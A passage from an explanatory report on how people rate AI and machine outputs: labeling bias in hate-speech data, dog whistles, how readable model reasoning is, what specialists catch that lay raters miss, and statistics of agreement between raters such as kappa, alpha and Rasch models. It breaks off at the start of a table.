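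In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether context changes how raters label tweets. They collected five ratings per tweet for 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, using different workers for each condition. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told that it was a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race.

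Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could be offensive to someone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers given the dialect information and 30.1% among those given the prompt about race. When workers rated whether the tweets offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a statistically significant difference, lowering the share from 26.9% to 18.0%.

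These results show that context changes people's ratings, but not that it makes them more accurate, because the experiment had no correct ratings to compare them against. Some workers may simply have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, and three quarters of the workers were white. A stronger test would include some tweets that speakers of the dialect had already judged hateful, to show whether context helps workers tell hateful tweets from harmless ones or only makes them more lenient.

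The labels matter beyond the rating task because developers train filters on them. The same researchers trained a filter on one widely used set of labelled tweets. Among tweets that people had not labelled offensive, the filter marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

Outsiders tend to miss the hidden meaning of dog whistles, expressions that sound ordinary to most people but carry a second, often hateful meaning for a particular group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) presents a glossary of 340 of them. "Cosmopolitan", for example, means "worldly" to many readers and "Jewish" to some antisemites, so a speaker who means "Jewish" can claim to have meant "worldly".

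A glossary helps raters start, but it can include only expressions its compilers know, and users change their vocabulary once outsiders learn it. It can also make raters suspicious of innocent sentences. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the hidden meanings of phrases in their glossary. It answered correctly 8.5% of the time when they asked only what a phrase meant, and 54.3% of the time when they also defined dog whistles and said that the phrase "secretly" meant something. Every phrase in the test was a dog whistle, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the same hint would lead GPT-3 to find a hidden meaning in an innocent phrase.

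Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, gave 62 online workers a set of 100 sentences. Half contained a dog whistle, and some of the rest used the same words innocently. Workers correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 66.8% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Their accuracy was 49.0% for identifying the expression and 47.3% for choosing its meaning from a list, which included an option for "not sure" or "not present". The researchers had vetted the workers on sentences without coded language, so unscreened workers might have done worse.

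All four language models in the comparison were more accurate than the workers at judging whether a dog whistle was present, scoring between 68% and 87%. However, the models sometimes answered correctly but identified another provocative word as the dog whistle. Raters should therefore have to name the expression and explain its meaning, since a correct yes or no may be as accidental as the correct label for the encoded tax number.

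Kruk and colleagues also tried an easier task, in which they gave the models an expression and its coded meaning and asked which of several sentences used it that way. This should also suit human raters, who could concentrate on the context without needing to know the code. But it only works for expressions somebody has already explained, and there is little research on finding new ones. *Making FETCH! Happen* (late 2024) found only two earlier studies of dog whistle detection in English.

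### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Developers hope that people can read it to catch mistakes or bad intentions. The reasoning is usually in ordinary language, so raters may think they have nothing to decode.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how a model uses its reasoning text. They deleted one sentence at a time from a model's solutions to simple arithmetic problems to see which deletions changed what the model wrote later. They then showed 80 English-speaking graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. Participants even saw what the model would have written without the correct sentence.

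Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. Neither education nor experience with AI made much difference.

In one question, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts on a different step. The earlier sentence that repeats the sprint length is a natural choice, but deleting it changes nothing, perhaps because the problem still gives the figure.

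The arithmetic was easy for the participants, so this doesn't mean they misunderstood it. Raters may do well at finding a wrong sum in the working, but it is much harder for them to say why the model reached its answer, because the sentence that seems to explain the answer may have had no effect on it.

Researchers also disagree about what makes reasoning readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4, according to whether the person who asked the question could follow the text without outside help. The text must be in the language of the question, but it can score high even if it is confused or wrong. A separate score covers whether any necessary steps are missing. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instead measures length, repetition and changes of direction, and tests whether a weaker model can continue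 from a partial solution, which it may be able to do even when a person would find the text exhausting to read.

Training can make a model's text harder to follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training a model only to get correct answers lowered its legibility score by 2.1 points, while training its reasoning to reflect how it reached the answer raised the score by 1.5. Another AI model gave these scores, so they are only indirect evidence about human readers.

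People find the raw text harder to understand. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies in which readers rated how well they understood different texts. The original reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, got a median of 3.46, while summaries, explanations written afterwards and reasoning generated by an algorithm to be correct got between 4.27 and 4.56. But these ratings only measure readers' own impressions. A summary can be easier to follow because it leaves out a mistake or hides a gap in the reasoning, and a rater who reads only the summary has no way to notice the problem.

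## What do specialists catch that other raters miss?

Even when a text is readable, a rater still has to judge whether it is correct. Employers can hire specialists for this, but they cost more than lay raters and are harder to find. Researchers have given the same material to both groups to see what specialists add.

### Science questions that a web search won't settle

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One of its makers explains in an undated post on an NYU site how they checked the questions. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with full access to the web. They could earn large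 bonuses for correct answers and spent over 35 minutes per question on average.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Someone who guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would need to know 12% of the answers to score 34%, and about 53% to score 65%.

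The specialists' score depends partly on the quality of the questions. In a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the question's writer, the specialist's own comments showed that the specialist had made a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the score to 74%, and some of the remaining questions are probably faulty.

The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably wider here than on everyday specialist questions, because the writers chose questions that a search engine wouldn't answer. Judging an answer also differs from producing one, because a rater usually sees an explanation, which may reveal a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. Still, the result suggests that an intelligent rater with a browser and half an hour can't stand in for a chemist.

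People often misquote these scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but the 65% comes from the full collection. Diamond includes a question only if both specialists got it right, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake, so specialists must have done much better on the subset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on Diamond, and comparing that with 65% exaggerates its lead over specialists. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker from the research organisation says models had largely exhausted the test as of the winter of 2025.

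### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation is a better comparison for rating work because its raters judge finished text. Hassan and colleagues claimed in 2018 that a machine had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that their raters were bilingual crowd workers, and that the studies supporting the use of such workers had tested older, weaker translation systems. Almost anyone can rank bad translations, but the errors that remain in good ones may be too subtle for a crowd worker to notice.

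In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They used ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including several by people. Six professional translators per language pair highlighted each error and recorded its type and severity, using a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A minor error usually carried a penalty of one point, a major one five, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. Three of the six translators rated each passage, and the researchers averaged their scores.

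This changes both the raters and the method, so a difference from crowd ratings could come from either. The researchers therefore also had crowd workers and a separate group of translators score the same passages on one simple scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the English-to-German results:

| | Crowd workers (0–6) | Translators (0–6) | Translators marking errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
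| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers were more lenient and distinguished much less clearly between the translations. Their scores for the ten sets spanned less than half a point, while the translators' spanned almost two points. Linguists had written the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. The crowd workers ranked it below the best machine translation, while both groups of translators ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the original.

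Crowd workers did worse on Chinese-to-English translation. On the 0–6 scale, they ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh. Both groups of translators ranked the two human translations highest.

The translators' error marks suggest that the crowd overlooked errors of accuracy. In the German translations, machine translations lost 3.3 times as many points as human ones for accuracy, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency. A reader can often spot clumsy German without looking at the English, but finding a mistranslation requires carefully comparing the two.

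The standard favours translators because other translators set it, and members of one profession may share tastes as well as knowledge. The crowd also rated each passage once instead of three times. But random errors should mostly cancel out over more than a thousand passages, so the smaller number of ratings probably doesn't explain why the crowd saw so little difference between good and bad translations. Many automatic scoring programs matched the translators' ranking better than the competition's original human ratings did.

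### Ranking systems and finding errors

The competition's organisers began using MQM to test automatic scoring programs in 2021. In 2022, eleven professional translators marked the German and Chinese material and four marked the Russian, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023).

Few people know MQM well, especially for less common languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method, ESA. Raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without naming the type. They then score the passage from 0 to 100, using the marked errors as a basis. Eight bilingual people tried ESA on translations by 12 machines and one human, and ten professionals with MQM experience marked the same material. Each group put 74 of the 78 possible pairs of translation systems in the same order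 as the competition's MQM raters.

This suggests that bilingual raters can replace MQM specialists for ranking translation systems. They would be much less useful to someone who needed to know whether one particular translation was safe to print, because they marked only 0.45 errors per passage, while the competition's raters had marked 3.37. Raters can overlook most errors and still rank systems correctly if they overlook about the same share in each system's translations. The hired professionals marked only slightly more errors, 0.53 per passage, so experience with the method doesn't guarantee a thorough search.

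The competition now mostly uses the simpler method, but it has largely kept professional raters. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that professional translators did the 2024 ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes professional annotators using the simpler method for all but two language pairs, which were still rated with MQM. In 2026, 383 annotators used the simpler method on 102,060 items, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

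In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) examined how well raters found errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. Three professional linguists marked each translation, and two linguists' marks served as the reference standard for the third's. Native Russian speakers with advanced English but no translation training marked the same texts. Some of these speakers saw two translations of each passage side by side, and others saw one at a time.

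| Raters | Standard's errors found | Serious errors found | Marks that matched the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third professional linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| Untrained bilinguals, side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Untrained bilinguals, one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| Competition annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% |

Bilingual raters who saw both translations found 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than those who saw one, and the professional linguist found another 7.5 points. Showing both translations therefore helped about as much as professional training, probably because raters could look for errors where the two differed. For serious errors, professional training made the larger difference.

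The competition annotators followed different instructions, which may have led them to mark fewer small faults, but they also missed most of the serious errors. Even the third linguist found fewer than half of what the other two marked, so a single specialist can miss a lot.

### How close does the specialism have to be?

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, published by Hwang, Naik and colleagues in March 2026, describes a small test of how much a rater's specialty within a field matters. They hired five people through the freelance site Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge AI-written research reports on computer science.

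In the "near-expert" setting, four of the five specialists sorted existing questions by whether they were within, near or outside their expertise. Each then judged reports on five questions, preferably ones within their expertise. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five wrote five questions of their own, on topics they knew intimately, and judged the reports that answered them. So the two settings used largely the same people, who were often working in their own field even as near-experts.

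Every question came with three reports by different AI systems. The raters flagged irrelevant passages, scored how well each report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. Then they ranked the reports, with ties allowed. An LLM judge scored the same reports, and the researchers checked how often it agreed with the rater on each pair of reports.

| Agreement with the LLM judge | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
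|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Whether citations fully support the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Whether the report covers what it should | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether passages are relevant | 43.3% | 54.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can imitate a general researcher better than it can imitate someone who knows the topic in depth. On citations, they think raters who knew the literature expected more support for each claim. But on relevance, the deep experts agreed with the judge more often, so agreement doesn't always fall as the human's expertise rises.

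The samples are also small. Raters agreed with the judge on 39 of 60 pairs in one setting and 43 of 75 in the other, and chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. The settings also differed in more than depth of knowledge. The deep-experts had written the questions, so they knew what they had meant to ask, which an equally knowledgeable colleague would not. The researchers also had to replace one of the AI systems, Elicit, between settings, but this doesn't readily explain the fall in agreement. Raters had often disagreed with the judge about Elicit's reports, so removing them would probably have raised agreement.

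The evidence about deference is somewhat stronger. The researchers revisited 151 passages where a rater and the judge had disagreed about relevance. They showed raters the judge's verdict, with its reasons where available, and let them keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Raters in both settings kept their answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched significantly more often than deep-experts, who more often called the difference subjective.

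A near-expert who switches may have learned something from the judge's explanation, or may have given in to its confident tone. Nobody knew the right answers, so the experiment can't show which happened. The significance test also treated the 151 decisions as independent, although only five people made them, so one very agreeable rater could have affected the result considerably.

In a separate check, 15 researchers in AI and language technology judged whether cited excerpts fully supported 80 claims. They agreed with the LLM judge on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported. Specialists may therefore be especially useful for finding claims that go slightly beyond their sources.

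### Organising expert review

An employer first has to get each item to someone who knows the subject. Asking raters to sort items by how well they know them, as Hwang and colleagues did, is cheap, though people may overestimate their knowledge. If raters can skip items, the remaining sample might contain only easy ones. For this reason, the 15 researchers' instructions discouraged skipping, though they could still skip claims beyond their expertise. Google's rule against skipping specialist prompts also helps keep hard items in the sample. It would be better to let raters skip an item and then send it to someone else, so that it gets a competent judgement and stays in the sample.

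Two specialists then review the item without seeing each other's work. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) describes one such process. Two experts read a manual and marked errors in ten groups of translations. The researchers gave them feedback and had them discuss their disagreements. After two rounds of this, the experts marked the remaining translations independently. Two other experts then approved or changed the results.

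The blind stage shows what each person found alone, and the later stage lets someone catch what both missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a second pass over earlier error marks improved the ratings even though professional translators had done the work. But reviewers who see earlier marks may accept them too readily, so their approval is weaker evidence than an independent judgement that agrees. Hiding which system wrote each text also helps. Freitag and colleagues did this, gave each translator the texts in a different random order, and varied which three of the six worked together.

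Written reasons make it possible to check a verdict. The specialists' comments on GPQA let its makers distinguish some mistakes by the specialists from possible faults in the questions, which the answers alone couldn't have done. Marking errors in a translation works similarly. Freitag and colleagues think it stops raters from penalizing a translation merely for not being literal, since they have to point to something wrong. Reasons take time to write, so a project with little money might require them only for rejections and a random sample of approvals.

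An item can go to a senior reviewer when specialists disagree with each other or with an LLM judge. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) had six medical experts mark AI-written answers right or wrong with the official answer in front of them. The experts discarded 167 of 1,200 items as bad questions. The researchers also dropped one expert whose marks on shared control items didn't match the others'. Of the 743 remaining answers, the experts accepted 220 and an LLM judge accepted 270.

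A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements to find their causes. Some answers contained the expected fact but added something false. Others misused medical terms or used nonexistent ones, such as Polish-English hybrids. The LLM judge tended to check for overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. A lay rater with the same answer key would probably miss them too, because the key doesn't cover the added claims. In other cases, the AI had answered a reasonable reading of the question that the key didn't allow for, so the review also exposed weaknesses in the key.

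An employer can also have specialists judge facts and lay raters judge clarity. This saves specialists' time, and lay raters are often better at judging whether a patient could follow an explanation, since a cardiologist may not notice unexplained jargon. It also limits the halo effect by keeping lay raters' impressions of style out of the accuracy score.

Splitting the work this way is less effective when a fault involves both facts and wording. An invented medical term looks like ordinary jargon to a lay rater, while a specialist who has been told to ignore wording may guess what the author meant and move on. Either rater may also miss a warning that is accurate but so vague that patients will misunderstand it. Specialists should therefore judge terminology as part of the facts, and someone should review both sets of comments together before the answer gets a final score.

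### What specialists cost, and when to do without them

GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, not counting the salary of the maker who wrote the post. Its experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Each question took roughly two hours of their time in total, and the three outsiders accounted for half of that. The raters in Hwang and colleagues' study earned $31 an hour. Ranking three reports took them 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25, while the detailed version took 90 minutes and cost about $47.

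Kocmi and colleagues estimate that a specialist's full error analysis of a translated passage can cost ten times as much as a simple score. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a project would need 951 rated passages per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to get close to their full ranking. Even with enough money, specialists can be hard to recruit, because many of the people with the deepest knowledge already have good jobs and don't want the work.

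An LLM judge can take over some of this work. The best one Popov and colleagues built found 60.3% of the errors in their standard, while the third linguist found 46.8%. The judge's marks matched the standard about as often as the linguist's, and it cost roughly a twentieth as much. However, it picked the better of two translations less often than the linguist did (69.3% against 75.3%). It also depended on specialists, who had marked the examples in its instructions and the translations used to test it.

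Trained lay raters are often good enough when anyone could see the fault, or when a fixed procedure, such as looking up a statute, will reveal it. They may also be good enough for ranking systems that differ a lot in quality. But they might miss more errors in one system's work than in another's, and the only way to check is to have specialists rate some of the same items.

Lay raters won't doubt a fluent answer with a hidden error, so specialists need to check a random sample of the answers lay raters accepted as well as the ones they doubted. This costs more than checking only the doubtful answers, but it gives an estimate of how many errors lay raters miss. Suppose lay raters accept 10,000 answers, and specialists check 200 of these and find 6 wrong. The best estimate is that 3% of the accepted answers, or 300, are wrong, though with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be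 from 1% to 6%. At 15 minutes per answer, the check takes 50 hours of specialist time, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000. An error rate of 3% may be fine for comparing two chatbots, but if the answers are drug doses for patients, a specialist should check every one.

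## What does disagreement between raters show?

Checking raters against specialists is expensive, so many projects report only how well their raters agree with each other. The kappas and alphas in earlier sections measure this agreement. It is cheap to measure because nobody needs to know the right answers, but that also means it can't show whether the raters were right. Low agreement does reveal a problem, but finding out what the problem is takes some extra work.

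### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label alike. Suppose they sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe. They agree that 45 are safe and 40 are unsafe, and disagree on the other 15, so their agreement is 85%. But percent agreement does not correct for chance, and the raters would have agreed on about half the answers by tossing coins.

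Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater used "safe" and "unsafe" as often as before but assigned them at random. In the example, one rater marks 49 answers unsafe and the other 46. By chance they would both say "unsafe" on 0.49 × 0.46 = 22.5% of answers and both say "safe" on 0.51 × 0.54 = 27.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

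Cohen's kappa compares only two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting how many pairs of raters agree on each item. It requires the same number of ratings for every item, but different people can rate different items.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. If the labels have no order, any two different labels count as 1. For scores, a common choice is the squared difference, so a 5 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 5 against a 1 counts as 16.

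Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it can be used when each rater sees only part of the material. But if raters leave the hard items blank, alpha measures agreement only on the easier ones. A project that lets raters answer "could not judge" should report how often they did so.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes alpha and Cohen's kappa as equivalent when two raters label every item. The two are usually close, but they can differ because alpha estimates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies.

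Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, that estimate is Pₑ = 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that raters give one of the labels. It is 50% when both labels are equally common and falls towards zero as one label becomes more common, whereas kappa's estimate rises towards 100%.

| Measure | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels, as a first look |
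| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who both label every item; a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, unordered labels, equal numbers of ratings per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing ratings, labels or scores |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels when one is much more common; a related measure, AC2, handles ordered scales |

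Many researchers call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who proposed these bands in 1977, offered no evidence for them. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the bands suit AC1 even less, because the same ratings can produce very different values of AC1 and kappa.

### When almost everything is safe

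Now suppose the two raters both mark 90 of the 100 answers safe and disagree on the other 10, with each rater marking five of those safe. They agree on 90% of the answers. Each rater has marked 95 answers safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

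Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare several measures on this case and others, including one where the raters also agree on five unsafe answers:

| | No answer marked unsafe by both | Five answers marked unsafe by both |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 85 |
| Both say unsafe | 0 | 5 |
| Raters split | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
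| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

They treat a low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox and recommend the B-statistic instead, which stays close to 90% in both cases. But the low kappa is a useful warning if the project needs to find unsafe answers. Each rater flagged five answers, none of them the same, so there is no sign that either can recognize an unsafe answer. AC1 hardly distinguishes these raters from the pair who agreed on five.

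The difference is clear when agreement is reported separately for each label, a method Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein. In the first case, 180 of the 190 "safe" labels (95%) match the other rater's label, but none of the 10 "unsafe" labels do. In the second, 94% of the "safe" labels and 50% of the "unsafe" labels match.

With so few unsafe answers, kappa is also unstable. If the first pair had agreed that just one of the disputed answers was unsafe, their kappa would have been 0.13. A project can get a more stable kappa by adding answers that are likely to be unsafe, but kappa on that sample may differ from kappa on the raters' ordinary work.

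The same problem appears in real data. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three Harvard doctoral students each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. When judging whether a text concerned commercial issues, pairs of students agreed on 90% of the texts on average, but alpha was 0.37. When judging whether a text concerned fiscal policy, they agreed on 88%, and alpha was 0.73. Commercial issues were rare, with fewer than 14% of those labels positive.

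### Agreement is not accuracy

Statisticians often use "reliability" to mean agreement between raters and "validity" to mean agreement with a correct standard. Raters can be perfectly reliable and still get a lot wrong.

Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are right and fluent, 40 are wrong but fluent, and 10 are visibly wrong. Two lay raters who accept everything fluent will accept the same 90 and reject the same 10. Their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but each has judged only 60 answers correctly.

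If two specialists rate the same answers, each is right 90% of the time on good and bad answers alike, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82 answers on average, because they are both right on 81 and both wrong on one. Their kappa is 0.64, well below the lay raters', though they are far more accurate.

| | Two lay raters | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 100% | 82% |
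| Kappa | 1 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |

Using agreement to select raters can also exclude the most accurate one. If a specialist who makes no mistakes joins the two lay raters, she agrees with each of them on 60 answers, a kappa of only 0.20, so a supervisor who drops whoever disagrees most with the group will drop her.

When every item has one right label, disagreement sets a lower limit on error. If two raters differ on 18% of items, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 9%. The 40 fluent errors show that agreement doesn't limit how high the error rate can be. Some statistical methods estimate accuracy from patterns of disagreement, but they need further assumptions about how raters make mistakes.

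### Finding the cause

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether people could judge if later research had resolved a scientific question. Automated systems had generated the questions using only older astronomy papers. For each of 90 items, two people separately judged whether later papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it again without resolving it, or left it alone. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.17.

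Mao attributes the disagreement to the categories, which seems plausible, since careful readers can disagree about how much progress counts as an answer. One rater may also have been stricter or have misunderstood some of the papers. Mao describes only one rater as a professional annotator, so a difference in experience may have contributed. A single kappa from two raters isn't enough to separate these explanations.

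The leading language models agreed with one another much better, with a kappa of 0.60, but all five models in the study agreed with the professional annotator at only 0.17 to 0.26. Anyone who validated a model against other models would have been far too confident in it, because the models may share tendencies, as the two lay raters did.

**Vague guidelines** are a fairly easy cause of disagreement to test for, because a project can rewrite the rules and have raters try again. Nakamura and colleagues did this for a task in which raters judged whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

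The three raters had written the new rules and had labelled the same texts before, so other raters might have improved less. But most of the recent language models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed with them more under the new rules. Two small, older models agreed with them less, perhaps because they handled the longer instructions poorly. A stronger test would use new raters and new texts.

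A clear rule can also be a bad one. If raters identify texts about domestic politics only by checking for the word "parliament", they will agree almost perfectly but miss texts that use other words.

**Differing severity** can make two raters disagree on every score while ranking the answers identically. If one rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation between their scores is 1. The intraclass correlation, a common measure for numerical scores, is also 1 in the version that measures only consistency, but 0.77 in the version that requires the scores themselves to match.

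Cohen's kappa can hide differences in severity between raters. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two cases in which two raters agree on 60 of 100 items. When one rater says "yes" to 60 items and the other to 70, kappa is 0.13. When they say "yes" to 60 and 30, kappa rises to 0.26, because raters who differ that much in how often they say "yes" would agree less by chance. A project should therefore check each rater's average as well as kappa.

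The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity directly. Weigle used it for the essay markers discussed earlier. In its simplest form, for a pass or fail on one criterion, it is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = B − D − C

P is the probability that the rater passes the answer, B is the answer's quality, D is how hard the criterion is to meet, and C is the rater's severity. For scales with more than two scores, the model adds a term for how hard each score is to reach.

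Suppose B − D is 1 for some answer. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 passes it 88% of the time, while a harsh one with a severity of +1 passes it 50% of the time. They will disagree on about half of such answers, even though they agree on what makes an answer good. Once the project has estimated their severities, it can adjust the scores. The model also identifies erratic raters, whose scores differ from its predictions by more than chance would explain.

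Raters' severity can be estimated only if their work overlaps. If one rater marks only chemistry answers, another marks only biology answers, and the chemistry marks are lower, nobody can tell whether the first rater is harsher or the chemistry answers are worse. The two raters can be compared if both mark a few of the same answers, or if a third rater marks some of each.

The model measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If every rater accepts answers that are fluent but wrong, the model will estimate that those answers are good. It would estimate that the two lay raters in the earlier example are equally severe and perfectly consistent.

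Comparing specialists with lay raters makes missing knowledge easier to find. If specialists agree with each other and lay raters don't, a lack of knowledge is a likely cause. If lay raters agree with each other but specialists consistently reject their answer, the lay raters probably share a misconception. A project can also give the lay raters the fact they lack, such as the normal dose of a drug, and see whether they change their minds.

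When specialists disagree too, more expertise may not help. Nakamura and colleagues recruited two experts for a study of climate security and three for one of fiscal policy, all with doctorates in political science and relevant experience. In each study, the experts labelled the 10 texts on which 13 language models had agreed most and the 10 on which the models had agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models had agreed most. On the other texts they agreed only 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two possible labels by tossing a coin.

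The study had only 40 comparisons between experts for each kind of text. The researchers also picked the most extreme texts, which probably made the drop in agreement larger than it would be between ordinary easy and hard texts. Still, the result suggests that running several models and looking at where they disagree is an inexpensive way to find items for specialists to discuss.

Crowd workers labelled the same texts and agreed relatively poorly on both kinds. They had trouble with texts that everyone else found easy, which suggests that inattention or lack of training also played a part.

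Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or rules, and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat a model as wrong when it differs from a person. They admit that their coders had no training or discussion, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Another problem with their conclusion is that people and models may both struggle with an item because it is hard, even though it has a definite answer, as when raters disagree about whether a tricky proof is valid.

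One should therefore conclude that a question has no single answer only after ruling out the other explanations for the disagreement. Raters can write down their reasons and read each other's. If one of them then admits to having missed something, the question was merely hard. If they agree on the facts and still defend different answers, more time and information are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

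A project team can decide such cases by adding a rule, though this makes the answer a convention. It can also report a range. If 30 of 100 texts clearly mention a topic and another 20 could go either way, the true share lies between 30% and 50%. Nakamura and colleagues recommend bounds of this kind. If many texts are ambiguous, however, the range may be too wide to be useful.

### How many raters each item needs

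More raters help when their disagreements are mostly random. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k ratings will be, based on ρ₁, the correlation between two single ratings of the same items:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

*PainterBench* (2026), which tests the creativity of drawings by language models, uses the agreement between raters to decide how many to hire. In an earlier collection of drawings, the correlation between single ratings of creativity was 0.39. With that correlation, averaging five ratings is enough to reach the project's reliability target of 0.75. Averaging eight raises the reliability to 0.84, and averaging sixteen raises it only to 0.91. Because its own pilot had just 30 drawings, the project planned for the low end of its estimate of agreement and chose 12 ratings per drawing.

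The formula counts shared errors as consistency, so a very reliable average can still be wrong.

A project comparing two AI models on a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more ratings of each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) supports using at least ten raters per item only for some purposes, although The Decoder reported, based on this study, that at least ten are needed.

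The researchers, from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated a comparison between two models. Model A answered the way human raters did, with the same spread of opinions on each item, and model B answered the same way with some noise added. They then varied the number of items and ratings to see when a statistical test could detect that A was better. They based the simulated ratings on real ones, including ratings of toxic comments and chatbot safety.

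They scored the models in several ways. One was to check how often a model's most common answer matched the human majority. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of answers. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic and a model does so 90% of the time, the majority is the same but the spread is quite different. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that revealed the difference, and the number per item that worked best at that total:

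| Data | Matching the majority | Matching the full spread |
|---|---|---|
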